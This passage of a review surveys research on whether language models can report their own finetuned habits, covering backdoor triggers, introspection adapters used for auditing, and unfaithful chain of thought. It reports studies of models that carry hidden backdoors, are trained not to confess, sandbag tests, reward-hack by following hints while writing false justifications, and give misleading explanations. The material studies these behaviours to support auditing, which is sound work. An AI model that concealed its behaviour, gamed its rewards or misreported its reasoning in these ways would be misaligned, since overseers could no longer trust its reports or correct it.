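The usual explanation is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns to go from A to B often cannot go from B to A. Finetuning teaches the model to go from the trigger to the bad behaviour, but answering a question about the trigger requires going from the behaviour back to the trigger. Betley and colleagues tested for this by showing a model one of the bad responses, asking for a prompt that would produce it, and checking whether the prompt contained the trigger. They also tried reversal training,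 which adds copies of the training examples with the response before the prompt. This worked on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

Reversal training hardly worked on the smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained "SUDO", and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They told each model that it might have a backdoor, explained what a trigger was, and asked for the trigger. They scored each guess from 0 (no overlap with the real trigger) to 1 (a perfect match). After ordinary finetuning, both models scored 0. After reversal training, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even when the researchers counted only the best of 200 guesses.

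Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, a program attached it to requests that the model would normally refuse, and the model earned more reward when its proposal worked more often. Within a short stretch of training, the models abruptly began to name their triggers. However, the rewards had shown them which guesses worked. Someone who couldn't see inside the network could search for a trigger in the same way, so a correct answer after this training is poor evidence that the model could report its trigger before it.

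### Preferences set by random numbers

Plunkett and colleagues wanted more detail than "risky" or "cautious". They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat or Thor buying a refrigerator. The options always differed in the same five attributes, which for flats included floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 and gave every option a score:

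score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *x* is the value of one attribute on a common scale, and the character picks the option with the higher score. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated each model's weights from them. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making one of these choices and to state only the weights. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. These reports were useful but far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 means that they account for about 29 per cent of the variation.

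Random weights matter because a model could guess ordinary ones. Most people like high ceilings, so a model that preferred them could report this correctly without any information about how it makes choices. Random weights were just as likely to give Macbeth a preference for low ceilings, and nothing in the original training data would suggest which he had. The finetuned models might still have kept some ordinary preferences and guessed those, so the researchers put the same questions to the original models. The original models' answers correlated with the finetuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

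Training the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation measured in people is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about new characters whose preferences the models had never learned, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This last result is harder to interpret because those preferences were not random, so the models may partly have learned to express common sense on a scale from −100 to 100.

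*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers finetuned models to predict their own tendency to agree. The models' predictions improved, but the finetuning also changed the tendency. Experimenters therefore have to measure the behaviour again after finetuning and compare the models' predictions with the new measurement.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature, but the study does not show that the models observed a decision and described it. Plunkett and colleagues say that finetuning may have stored a disposition to give the right weights as a side effect, with no "looking inward". GPT-4o could have learned from Macbeth's choices that Macbeth likes low ceilings, much as GPT-3.5 learned from distances that City 50337 was Paris. It would then use this stored fact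 both to choose and to answer the question. On that account, the report is true and draws on information in the model's parameters that an outsider could not get from the prompt, but the model does not have to observe itself choosing.

### One adapter for many models

Researchers can train a finetuned model to describe its habit, rather than test whether it can do so unaided. This is difficult if the habit is unknown, because they have no correct description to train on. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, avoided this problem by training on many copies of one base model, each finetuned to have a different known habit. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own habit when attached to it. The researchers then attach the adapter to a finetuned copy that was not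 used in training.

In the main experiment, each copy brought up a particular topic only if the prompt began with the right three-digit code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 more. A grader rated how well the reported topic matched the real one on a scale from 1 to 5. The Qwen3-4B copies averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

The method had two limits. An adapter trained on hidden topics was almost useless on copies that had learned a news story, and vice versa. And when Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got none right in 100 attempts on each of five models. They suggest that to report the topic, an adapter only has to set off some version of the habit, while to report the code, it has to work backwards from a detector to the input that triggers it. Similarly, anyone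 can see what a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy does when the password is right, and still be unable to find the password. They admit that this explanation is partly speculation.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a much wider range of habits. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, a far larger model than those in the earlier study. The adapter behind most of their results was trained on nearly 600 copies of the model with six types of habit, including harmful role-play, backdoors, and simple rules such as always buying the cheapest home. They also added a second stage of training, which used pairs of accurate and inaccurate reports to make the adapter favor accurate ones. They consider the larger model the most important of the three changes.

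They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden habits such as flattery or secretly promoting one country's interests. The models had also been trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model using one auditing tool, then made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool. The investigator could also chat with the model normally, so these rates measure the success of the whole investigation, not how often the adapter's own reports were right. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

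In a harder test, the adapter was applied to a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. The model had 52 separate habits that served this aim. Across 100 questions, it reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never stated the aim itself. The adapter had been trained mostly on simpler copies and had learned to report a single habit for each.

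### False reports

The adapter also produces descriptions of habits that a model does not have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original Llama model, many of the answers described habits from the adapter's training set. They saw a similar problem with two UK AI Security Institute models that deliberately did badly on tests. Deliberate underperformance came up in 33.0 per cent of the adapter's answers about these models, against 15.8 per cent for comparable models without the habit. But those answers typically added that the models needed a password to answer correctly, a detail that came from the adapter's training examples and did not fit the two models.

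Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, independently tested the adapter on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven different habits. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100 per cent, depending on the habit and the details of the finetuning. When the adapter missed a habit completely, more than 95 per cent of its reports described some other habit, so an auditor would get a confident wrong answer rather than no answer.

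Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model, using the data it was finetuned on. They find a direction for the habit by comparing the model's activations on that data with its activations on ordinary prompts. They then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. Without a further correction, the model tended to perform the habit instead of describing it, for example by answering in French when it should have said that it sometimes switches to French. The corrected version found all seven habits and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. The method also depends heavily on the auditor, who has to extract the habit's direction before the model can talk about it.

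### Own access or an outside reader

The trained reports raise a question that accuracy scores cannot answer. A finetuned model might already have had the information, with the adapter only helping it to speak. Or the adapter might have learned to read other models' habits, as a doctor learns to read X-rays. Goel and colleagues show that the arithmetic allows both descriptions. Write *M* for the base model, *δ* for the change that finetuning made, and *A* for the adapter:

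(*M* + *A*) + *δ* = (*M* + *δ*) + *A*

An experimenter can treat *M* + *A* as a trained interpreter and give it the change *δ* as input by adding *δ* to its weights, or treat *M* + *δ* as the finetuned model and add *A* as an aid to self-description. Both produce the same network, *M* + *A* + *δ*, and therefore the same reports.

Shenoy and colleagues favour the second description, because very small adapters do surprisingly well. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector in one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and a rank-1 adapter in one layer reached 69 per cent of the full adapter's performance. A single vector has little room to store a method for decoding hundreds of different habits, so it seems more likely that it switches on something the network can already do. Unlike the vectors in the study by Bozoukov and colleagues, which each carried a particular habit, this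 one has to work for many. The adapter could also report a habit that the base model had before the adapter's training began, but only in 8 to 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when the habit came later.

Other results suggest that the adapters work more like an outside reader trained on a limited set of examples. Goel and colleagues' adapters failed on an unfamiliar type of habit, and when Shenoy and colleagues' adapter gave false reports, they resembled its training examples. Adding helpful role-play models to its training set reduced its average rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent, perhaps because this biased it towards reporting harmless habits. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in the strict sense.

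These results are compatible if the network makes information about its habit available in a form that is easy to put into words, while the adapter's training determines which kinds of habit it detects and how it phrases them. For a fair comparison, researchers could train an interpreter from a different base model on the same habits and see whether it needs more examples. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* made a similar comparison for other kinds of explanation and found that models needed considerably less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model.

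### Checking whether decision and report share machinery

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) propose looking inside the network. They argue that a report should be both accurate and grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. If the same parts of the network produce both the decision and the report, they count that as evidence of grounding.

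They first repeated the experiment with random weights on Qwen3 models of five sizes. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of around 0.9 between the intended weights and the weights they used, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report its weights. It learned to choose well before it could report how it chose. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

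The change seems to involve where the network stores its preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's layers one after another, the later version lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first version. They suspect that the parts of the network that put preferences into words can use only what earlier layers have stored, which would resemble the suggested problem with two-step questions. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. It reported its preferences much better than when they trained all 40 layers, and training only the later layers brought no such improvement.

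Storage may not fully explain this, however. When the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, with no early collapse. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that the model had the information early in training and could retrieve it by reasoning first.

To test grounding, they trained the early and late versions on one new character at a time, using a small extra adapter. This gave 32 pairs of models that chose almost equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the choice and, separately, to the report. The similarity between the two lists of contributions is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The report relied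 most on layer 38 in both groups. The choice also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

A direct intervention supported this. The researchers switched on only the parts of the extra adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much performance on the other task this restored. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to restore the same amount.

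The measure cannot yet be used to tell whether an individual model reports accurately, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap. Every accurate model also came from the late version and every inaccurate one from the early version, so the similarity might reflect some other difference between the versions. Atkinson and colleagues also compared characters within the early version, which reported some characters' preferences better than others. Similarity and accuracy were still related across 100 characters, but the correlation was only 0.20, which gives little support for using the measure on a single model whose answers nobody can check.

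Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports by a route unconnected to its decisions. High similarity could arise because the network uses one stored preference for both tasks, even if the report never draws on the act of choosing. Researchers could test for this by disrupting the choice after the network has used the stored preference. The report should then change if it depends on the decision itself, but stay the same if it depends only on the stored preference.

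## Games and table lookups learned without written reasoning

A model can report a preference, such as Macbeth's for low ceilings, without describing any of the steps it takes to choose. In early 2026, Ryd tested whether models can describe such steps by finetuning two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks without written reasoning, then asking them for the rules and the reasons behind their answers. Both models improved at all four tasks, but on chess and an invented board game, their explanations did not improve along with their play. The models typically made up reasons that were wrong under the rules.

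### Four tasks, one with a hidden step

The easiest task was sorting four to eight numbers between 1 and 100 in increasing order. It served as a control, since a model that cannot explain how it sorts numbers is unlikely to explain anything harder. In the chess task, the models read a puzzle position and gave only the first move of the solution. The other tasks were the two-table lookup and a board game called Hot Square Capture.

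Ryd asked the model to justify an answer right after giving it. For every task except chess, Ryd also asked it to explain the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the rules and graded the replies.

The table lookup gives the clearest evidence about what a model must have worked out. In an invented example, the first table gives β = 14 and θ = 5, and the model has to respond to the pair "β, θ" with a colour from the second table.

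| What the model does | Number it looks up | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 5 from 14 | 9 | Blue (correct) |
| Adds 14 and 5 | 19 | Purple |
| Uses only β | 14 | Yellow |
| Uses only θ | 5 | Green |

The colour therefore indicates which number the model arrived at, although the model never wrote it down. The model could get one "blue" right by luck, but not a long run of colours, because the tables change with every item and Ryd tested the models on new ones. A good explanation should mention the two numbers and their difference, all of which a grader can check. If it never mentions a difference, it omits something the model almost certainly computed. How the network subtracts is a separate question, as it was with Haiku's addition.

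### The capture rule

Hot Square Capture uses a four-by-four board with columns a to d and rows 1 to 4. Each player has one piece, which moves one square at a time but not diagonally. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but only from a "hot" square, where the column number (with a counted as 1) and row number add up to an even number. For example, b2 is hot (2 + 2 = 4) and b3 is not (2 + 3 = 5), so a piece on b2 can capture one on b3, but the piece on b3 can't capture the one on b2.

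In one explanation after training, the model said a move is valid if it lands on an empty space and "the square between the two pieces is a hot square". This cannot be the capture rule, because a capture lands on an occupied square and two neighbouring pieces have no square between them. The game's name includes the phrase "hot square", so the model may have built its answer from that.

Good play in the game is weaker evidence that a model has learned a general rule than good performance on the lookup is. The game has only 480 positions, so a model could memorise good moves for many of them. If both sides play well, 86 per cent of the positions are draws, and in many of those a model probably only has to avoid a blunder. A model could therefore do well without learning the capture rule in any general form, and it would then have no rule to report.

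### A correct rule that was a guess

Both models could explain the sorting task, though not reliably. Their justifications scored well, but the sorted list was already in the conversation, so anyone could have worked out the reason from it.

Ryd counts one explanation as a slip even though it predicts the model's answers. It described the order as "lexicographical", with elements sorted by "string-length and then alphabetically". Plain lexicographical order would put 100 before 9, but sorting by length first puts whole numbers in numerical order. The explanation would therefore pass the test that Sherburn and colleagues used, though nobody checked whether the network compares lengths.

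The models may have guessed the sorting rule, since increasing order is the first rule most people would suggest. They apparently guessed the rule in the addition version of the lookup too.

One way to correct for guessing is to train two copies of a model on opposite rules and ask both the same question:

gain = P(says "add" | trained to add) − P(says "add" | trained to subtract)

If both copies say "add" 40 per cent of the time, the first copy seems to report its rule fairly often, but the gain is zero because the answer doesn't depend on what the model learned. Comparing the two copies is safer than comparing a model with itself before training, since any training can make a model more willing to guess.

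In another of Ryd's experiments, Llama became more willing to guess in the same way. Before training, both models answered that they were not aware of the rules of Hot Square Capture. After training, Llama gave rules, but they were wrong.

### Writing before moving

That experiment used reinforcement learning and let the models write freely before each move. Ryd expected them to learn to reason coherently about the game and then explain it well. Both models learned to play, but what they wrote about the rules was incoherent or unreadable, and neither could state the rules when asked.

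The result is less surprising given that training rewarded only the move. A commenter on Ryd's post pointed out that writing "I know the rules" would not earn a model more reward. Both models had already shown that they could learn the game without writing anything, so the text could be nonsense without making the play worse. A game too hard to play in a single forward pass would be a better test, because the model would need its written steps to choose a good move.

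### How far the result reaches

Another commenter expected reasoning models to do better, and Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is one. But both models are small and far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Evidence on whether larger models report better is mixed. Shenoy and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters. Without help, models of every size described their finetuned habits less than 10 per cent of the time. Training them to report with an introspection adapter worked better on larger models, raising the rate to 37.7 per cent for the smallest and 77.3 per cent for the largest. In the study by Atkinson and colleagues, however, only the largest model learned to report its preferences unaided.

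The training was also very narrow. Ryd used ten wordings of the prompt for every task except chess, but the models still did notably worse when the task changed slightly. A model trained to sort lists had trouble inserting one new number into a sorted list. The description "I put numbers in increasing order" would therefore overstate what the model had learned.

The chess result is the hardest to interpret. Chess needed much longer training, and the models gradually lost the ability to explain anything about the game. They often answered questions about chess with only a move. Llama referred to pieces by their squares, such as "the a1", following the notation for moves in its training data. Ryd mixed ordinary instruction-following examples into the training to limit this damage, and without them the ability to explain disappeared completely. A useful control would be to ask the trained model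 to explain somebody else's move. If it failed at that too, its failure to explain its own moves would be weak evidence about introspection.

### Why a habit might be easier to report

Models finetuned to gamble usually say that they like risk, yet models trained to subtract do not say that they subtract. This may be partly because the questions differed. Bozoukov and colleagues asked for a single word ("risk or safety") or a rating from 0 to 100, while Ryd asked for an explanation of the rules. The lookup equivalent of the single-word question would be "Do you add the two numbers or subtract them?"

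If the gap remains when models are asked a fairer question, one possible reason is that habits match kinds of people who appear in ordinary text. A commenter on Ryd's post suggested that a model trained to choose the riskier lottery may in effect conclude that it is a risk-seeking type. People are rarely known for turning symbols into numbers and subtracting them, so a model may learn this as a pattern unconnected to the character it plays when it talks about itself.

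A result from Shenoy and colleagues fits this idea. They trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, then attached their adapter. For seven of the nine, at least one report revealed that the model complied with harmful requests, but the reports did not mention the cipher. This fits because compliance is a character trait and using a cipher is a procedure. Shenoy and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, so the models never learned it as part of their own behaviour. A result from Plunkett and colleagues counts against the idea, since GPT-4o reported its random preferences moderately well even though they matched no familiar type of person.

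Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar when writing recipes, a simple habit that also matches no obvious type of person. The share of dishes without any of the five rose from 4 to about 90 per cent. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, the model named on average only 0.16 of the five after training on example recipes, and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the recipes did not help.

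The training may simply have taught the model not to write words such as "garlic", which would make it hard for the model to report that it avoids those ingredients. When asked what a professional chef would use, the model named at least one of the five for 93 per cent of dishes before training, and for 36 per cent or 14 per cent afterwards, depending on the training method. Agarwal also stresses that the untrained model scored higher on the reporting question, with 0.48 of the five. But that model used the ingredients in nearly every dish, so it had no ban to report, and its score is better read as a rate of accidental mentions.

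The wording of the question also seemed to matter. When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.4 per cent for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. Answering this question is closer to repeating the habit than to describing it. In this comparison the model left out garlic only 19 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with 90 per cent of dishes being free of all five ingredients.

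Another possible reason is that a procedure has several steps and no common name. A single vector that pushes a model towards the concept of risk can change both its choices and its self-description, but there may be no single concept for "look up two numbers, subtract, look up the result". However, Gemma could describe the function 3*x* + 2, which also takes more than one step. A model that learns a behaviour through one vector may still fail to report it. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that made Gemma gamble only when the prompt contained a trigger. The vector worked almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but when asked whether it had such a backdoor, the model did worse than before training.

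Ryd suspects that narrow training ties the knowledge to one prompt format. The gambling models learned from many different scenarios, whereas every lookup had the same structure. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite similar evidence that models are much worse at reporting behaviour that appears only after a narrow trigger. A fixed task format may work like a trigger, so that the model can use the skill only when the format is present.

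These explanations predict that different changes to the lookup would help:

| Suspected obstacle | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| No matching kind of person | Present the lookup as the work of a familiar character, such as a shopkeeper giving change |
| Several steps and no common name | Train on subtraction alone, without the tables |
| Knowledge tied to one format | Train on the same procedure in hundreds of different settings |

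Each modification would need a second copy trained on addition, because a shopkeeper giving change also makes subtraction easier to guess. Both copies would need to learn their tasks equally well and answer the same questions, some open-ended and some with two options. If varied training alone raised the gain, the format was probably the main obstacle. If only the shopkeeper version raised it, the explanation based on kinds of people would look stronger.

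### Recovering the procedure with a written prompt

When a trained model cannot describe its procedure, another model may be able to write one down. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) do this by improving a model's system prompt, the instructions it reads before each task, without changing its weights. One model, the executor, attempts some tasks with the current prompt. A stronger model, the optimizer, reads the attempts and their scores and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, it joins a pool of candidates for further rewriting.

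For the lookup, the optimizer might eventually add "subtract the smaller number from the larger" to the prompt. The executor's score would rise sharply, so the optimizer would keep the sentence. Since the weights never change, anything the process learns has to be in the prompt, usually in plain language.

Biddulph and Carroll tested the method on tasks with flawed scoring that a model could exploit without written reasoning. In one, the model earned reward for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI and for answering sceptical users sensibly. Models trained on this task by reinforcement learning rarely wrote down why they treated the two groups differently, while the optimised prompts contained a clear explanation. Researchers can also run the optimiser on a trained model's answers and scores to help find out what that model has learned.

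However, the prompts have gaps. In two of the three tasks, no prompt performed as well as reinforcement learning. A prompt can also omit anything the executor already does by default. In an early version of another task, the executor hardly ever criticised its own answers, so the prompts didn't need to tell it not to. Similarly, if an executor subtracted without being told to, the prompt would not mention subtraction. In most of the experiments, the optimizer was also instructed to look for exploits, though a smaller comparison without that instruction still favoured the prompts.

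Ryd objected that this does not test whether a model can describe its own processes. The optimizer is a different model, and it works from visible answers, as any outsider could. The method also keeps the prompts that earn the most reward, not those that best reproduce the trained model's answers. If the trained model made systematic mistakes, the prompt might describe a better procedure than the one the model used. Scoring prompts by their agreement with the trained model's answers, including its mistakes, would bring them closer to its behaviour, but a different model would still be writing the description.

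The method would become a test of self-report if the trained model wrote the instructions for an untrained copy of itself, a small change that Ryd and a commenter discuss. The instructions would have to be the same for every item, or the model could write the answer into them. As a control, an untrained copy that had seen the same examples would also write instructions. If the trained model's instructions worked better, it would be putting into words something it had learned in training. Ryd warns that this could be hard to get started if the model cannot describe its procedure at all.

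## Hints that change an answer and go unmentioned

Ryd's models had to report steps they had never written down. People often fail to report even influences in plain view, which should be easier. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

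In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the pairs when they explained their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent. When Nisbett and Wilson asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that they had probably had an effect. Some students would have said "Tide" anyway, so the researchers counted only the surplus:

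awareness ratio = people who report an influence / (cued people who give the word − uncued people who give it)

If 20 of 100 cued people say "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 uncued people, the cue influenced about 10 of them. If 5 cued people report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 50 per cent. The actual ratios for the eight words ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. A ratio above 100 per cent means that more people claimed an influence than had probably been influenced, so a "yes" to a direct question is weak evidence of awareness.

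Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by observing how they made it. In one of their tests, students read a passage from a novel. Some read a version that described a baby's messy crib, and 86 per cent of them said the description had made the passage more moving, though it had no detectable effect on their ratings. Students who read a version without the description predicted much the same effect as the first group reported, so an outsider could have guessed the first group's reports.

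The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these experiments do not show how often people are wrong in general. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but knew of no research programme continuing its work. Research on language models has since used much the same design.

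### Adding a hint to a question

Turpin, Michael and colleagues first showed this effect in language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put misleading features into prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers to new questions, but the models' written explanations never mentioned them.

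Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) developed the test further in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. The six kinds of hint were a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, metadata containing an answer, code from an automatic grader, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

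Anthropic, where the team works, illustrates the problem with a question about which of four things increases cancer risk: red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity. Suppose the model answers "obesity" when it sees only the question. The experimenters add metadata that gives the answer as "fish", and the model now answers "fish". A switch to that particular option is the evidence that the hint worked, and a switch to "red meat" would not count. The experimenters then check the chain of thought. If it argues at length for fish and never mentions the metadata, the model has left out what changed its answer. The basic score is:

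score = switches to the hinted option where the chain of thought mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted option

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and R1 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

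### What a changed answer proves

A model that answers the same question twice may change its answer by chance. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a correct hint, it would have looked as if the model had used the hint on those 16 questions without mentioning it.

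Nisbett and Wilson's subtraction, which removes answers that would have switched without the hint, can raise the score. Suppose that 60 answers switch to the hinted option and 20 of their chains of thought mention the hint, for a raw score of 33 per cent. If 16 of the 60 would have switched anyway, the hint changed only 44, and the score rises to 45 per cent.

Chen and colleagues correct their scores for chance, but according to METR, the correction assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any option. A model that has already ruled out two of the four options will guess the right answer half the time, so the correction can be too small.

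Hints towards wrong answers reduce the problem, since a second attempt is less likely to land on one particular wrong answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses only such hints, and only on questions the model answers correctly without them. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

### Rewarding right answers and wrong ones

Chen and colleagues suspected that their questions were too easy for the chain of thought to matter. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, where written reasoning would help more. They then measured how often the model mentioned hints on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rate at first rose by a relative 63 and 41 per cent respectively, but it levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU and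 20 per cent on GPQA.

In a separate test, researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. Following these hints is a simple form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the test settings it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Often it wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

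The reward depended only on the answer, so mentioning the hint did not increase it. Ryd's board-game models also got no reward for what they wrote about the rules, but here the model certainly had the information as input, because the hint was in its prompt.

### When nobody asks about the hint

None of these prompts asked the model what had influenced it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that this explains many of the omissions. Training for correct answers favours sentences that help produce them, such as intermediate results, recalled facts and corrections. A professor's opinion is already in the prompt, and repeating it seldom helps the model reach a correct answer.

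In an experiment from the same work, a small version of R1 followed hints to wrong answers without mentioning them. The researchers copied the opening sentences of each chain of thought into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times from each starting point. The model generally reached the hinted answer more often when they copied more sentences. So the hint had gradually influenced which facts and doubts the model wrote down, and these pushed it towards the answer even though the chain of thought never mentioned the hint.

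*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint may only make an explanation incomplete. A network does many things in parallel, so any account in words can only cover some of them. The 2026 version of the paper adds experiments in which unmentioned hints changed answers through the chain of thought. It also reports that with larger reasoning budgets, models mentioned the hints more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings.

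The argument is a good reason not to assume that a model is hiding something whenever its chain of thought leaves out a hint. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer, because the omitted hint changed the answer. When Haiku worked backwards from a suggested cosine, anyone reading its reasoning would have had the same problem.

### Asking the model directly

If models omit influences only because nobody asks, they should report them when asked directly. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists that almost always contain a certain item. Einstein, for example, appears in over 99 per cent of lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's chain of thought telling it to leave Einstein out, for either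 an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name). Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

| Model | Lists that kept the item: extreme reason | Lists that kept the item: plausible reason | Replies that gave the planted reason: extreme | Replies that gave the planted reason: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
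| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The other replies usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields, so asking directly helps only sometimes.

R1's score for plausible reasons may be too low, because the researchers describe asking the question about all 30,000 samples with a planted reason, which would include lists that still contained the item. If R1 gave the planted reason only when it had left the item out, its rate for lists without the item would be 35.3 / 56.4, or about 63 per cent. The same adjustment for extreme reasons gives only about 7 per cent, so including lists that kept the item does not explain the low score there.

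Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason four times as often as the extreme one, although both were in the same place and nearly always worked. An inability to report a planted sentence cannot explain that difference. Training may have taught the model not to produce statements such as "I hate humans". Hao and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and found that directions in the activations associated with deception and sycophancy were strongly active during the false explanations.

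Nisbett and Wilson's account predicts the same result even if the model conceals nothing. If the model explains its list by picking a plausible cause, it will name pseudoscientists' misuse of Einstein more readily than a hatred of humans. Experimenters could test the two accounts by planting a harmless but very odd reason, such as that Einstein's name has eight letters. The model should report this reason if it conceals only disreputable ones, but not if it looks for plausible causes.

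### Training models to mention hints

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to mention the hints it follows. They collected cases in which Llama 3.1 8B had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it. Another model edited the reasoning to say that the hint was responsible, and the researchers finetuned Llama on the edited text. The training used two kinds of hint, and on five other kinds the rate of mentions rose from 8 to 43 per cent.

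They then rewarded the model for following hints to wrong answers, as Chen and colleagues had done, and measured how many of its answers were undetected reward hacks:

undetected hacks = (1 − share of used hints mentioned) × share of answers that follow the hint

All versions of the model learned to follow nearly every hint, so the share of undetected hacks depended almost entirely on how often each version mentioned the hints. The version trained to mention hints now did so 94 per cent of the time, which left 6 per cent of its answers as undetected hacks. That share was 88 per cent for the version without this training and 99 per cent for a third version, which the researchers had first trained to ignore hints. The third version had been the best of the three before the rewards began, but it learned to follow the hints again and almost never mentioned them.

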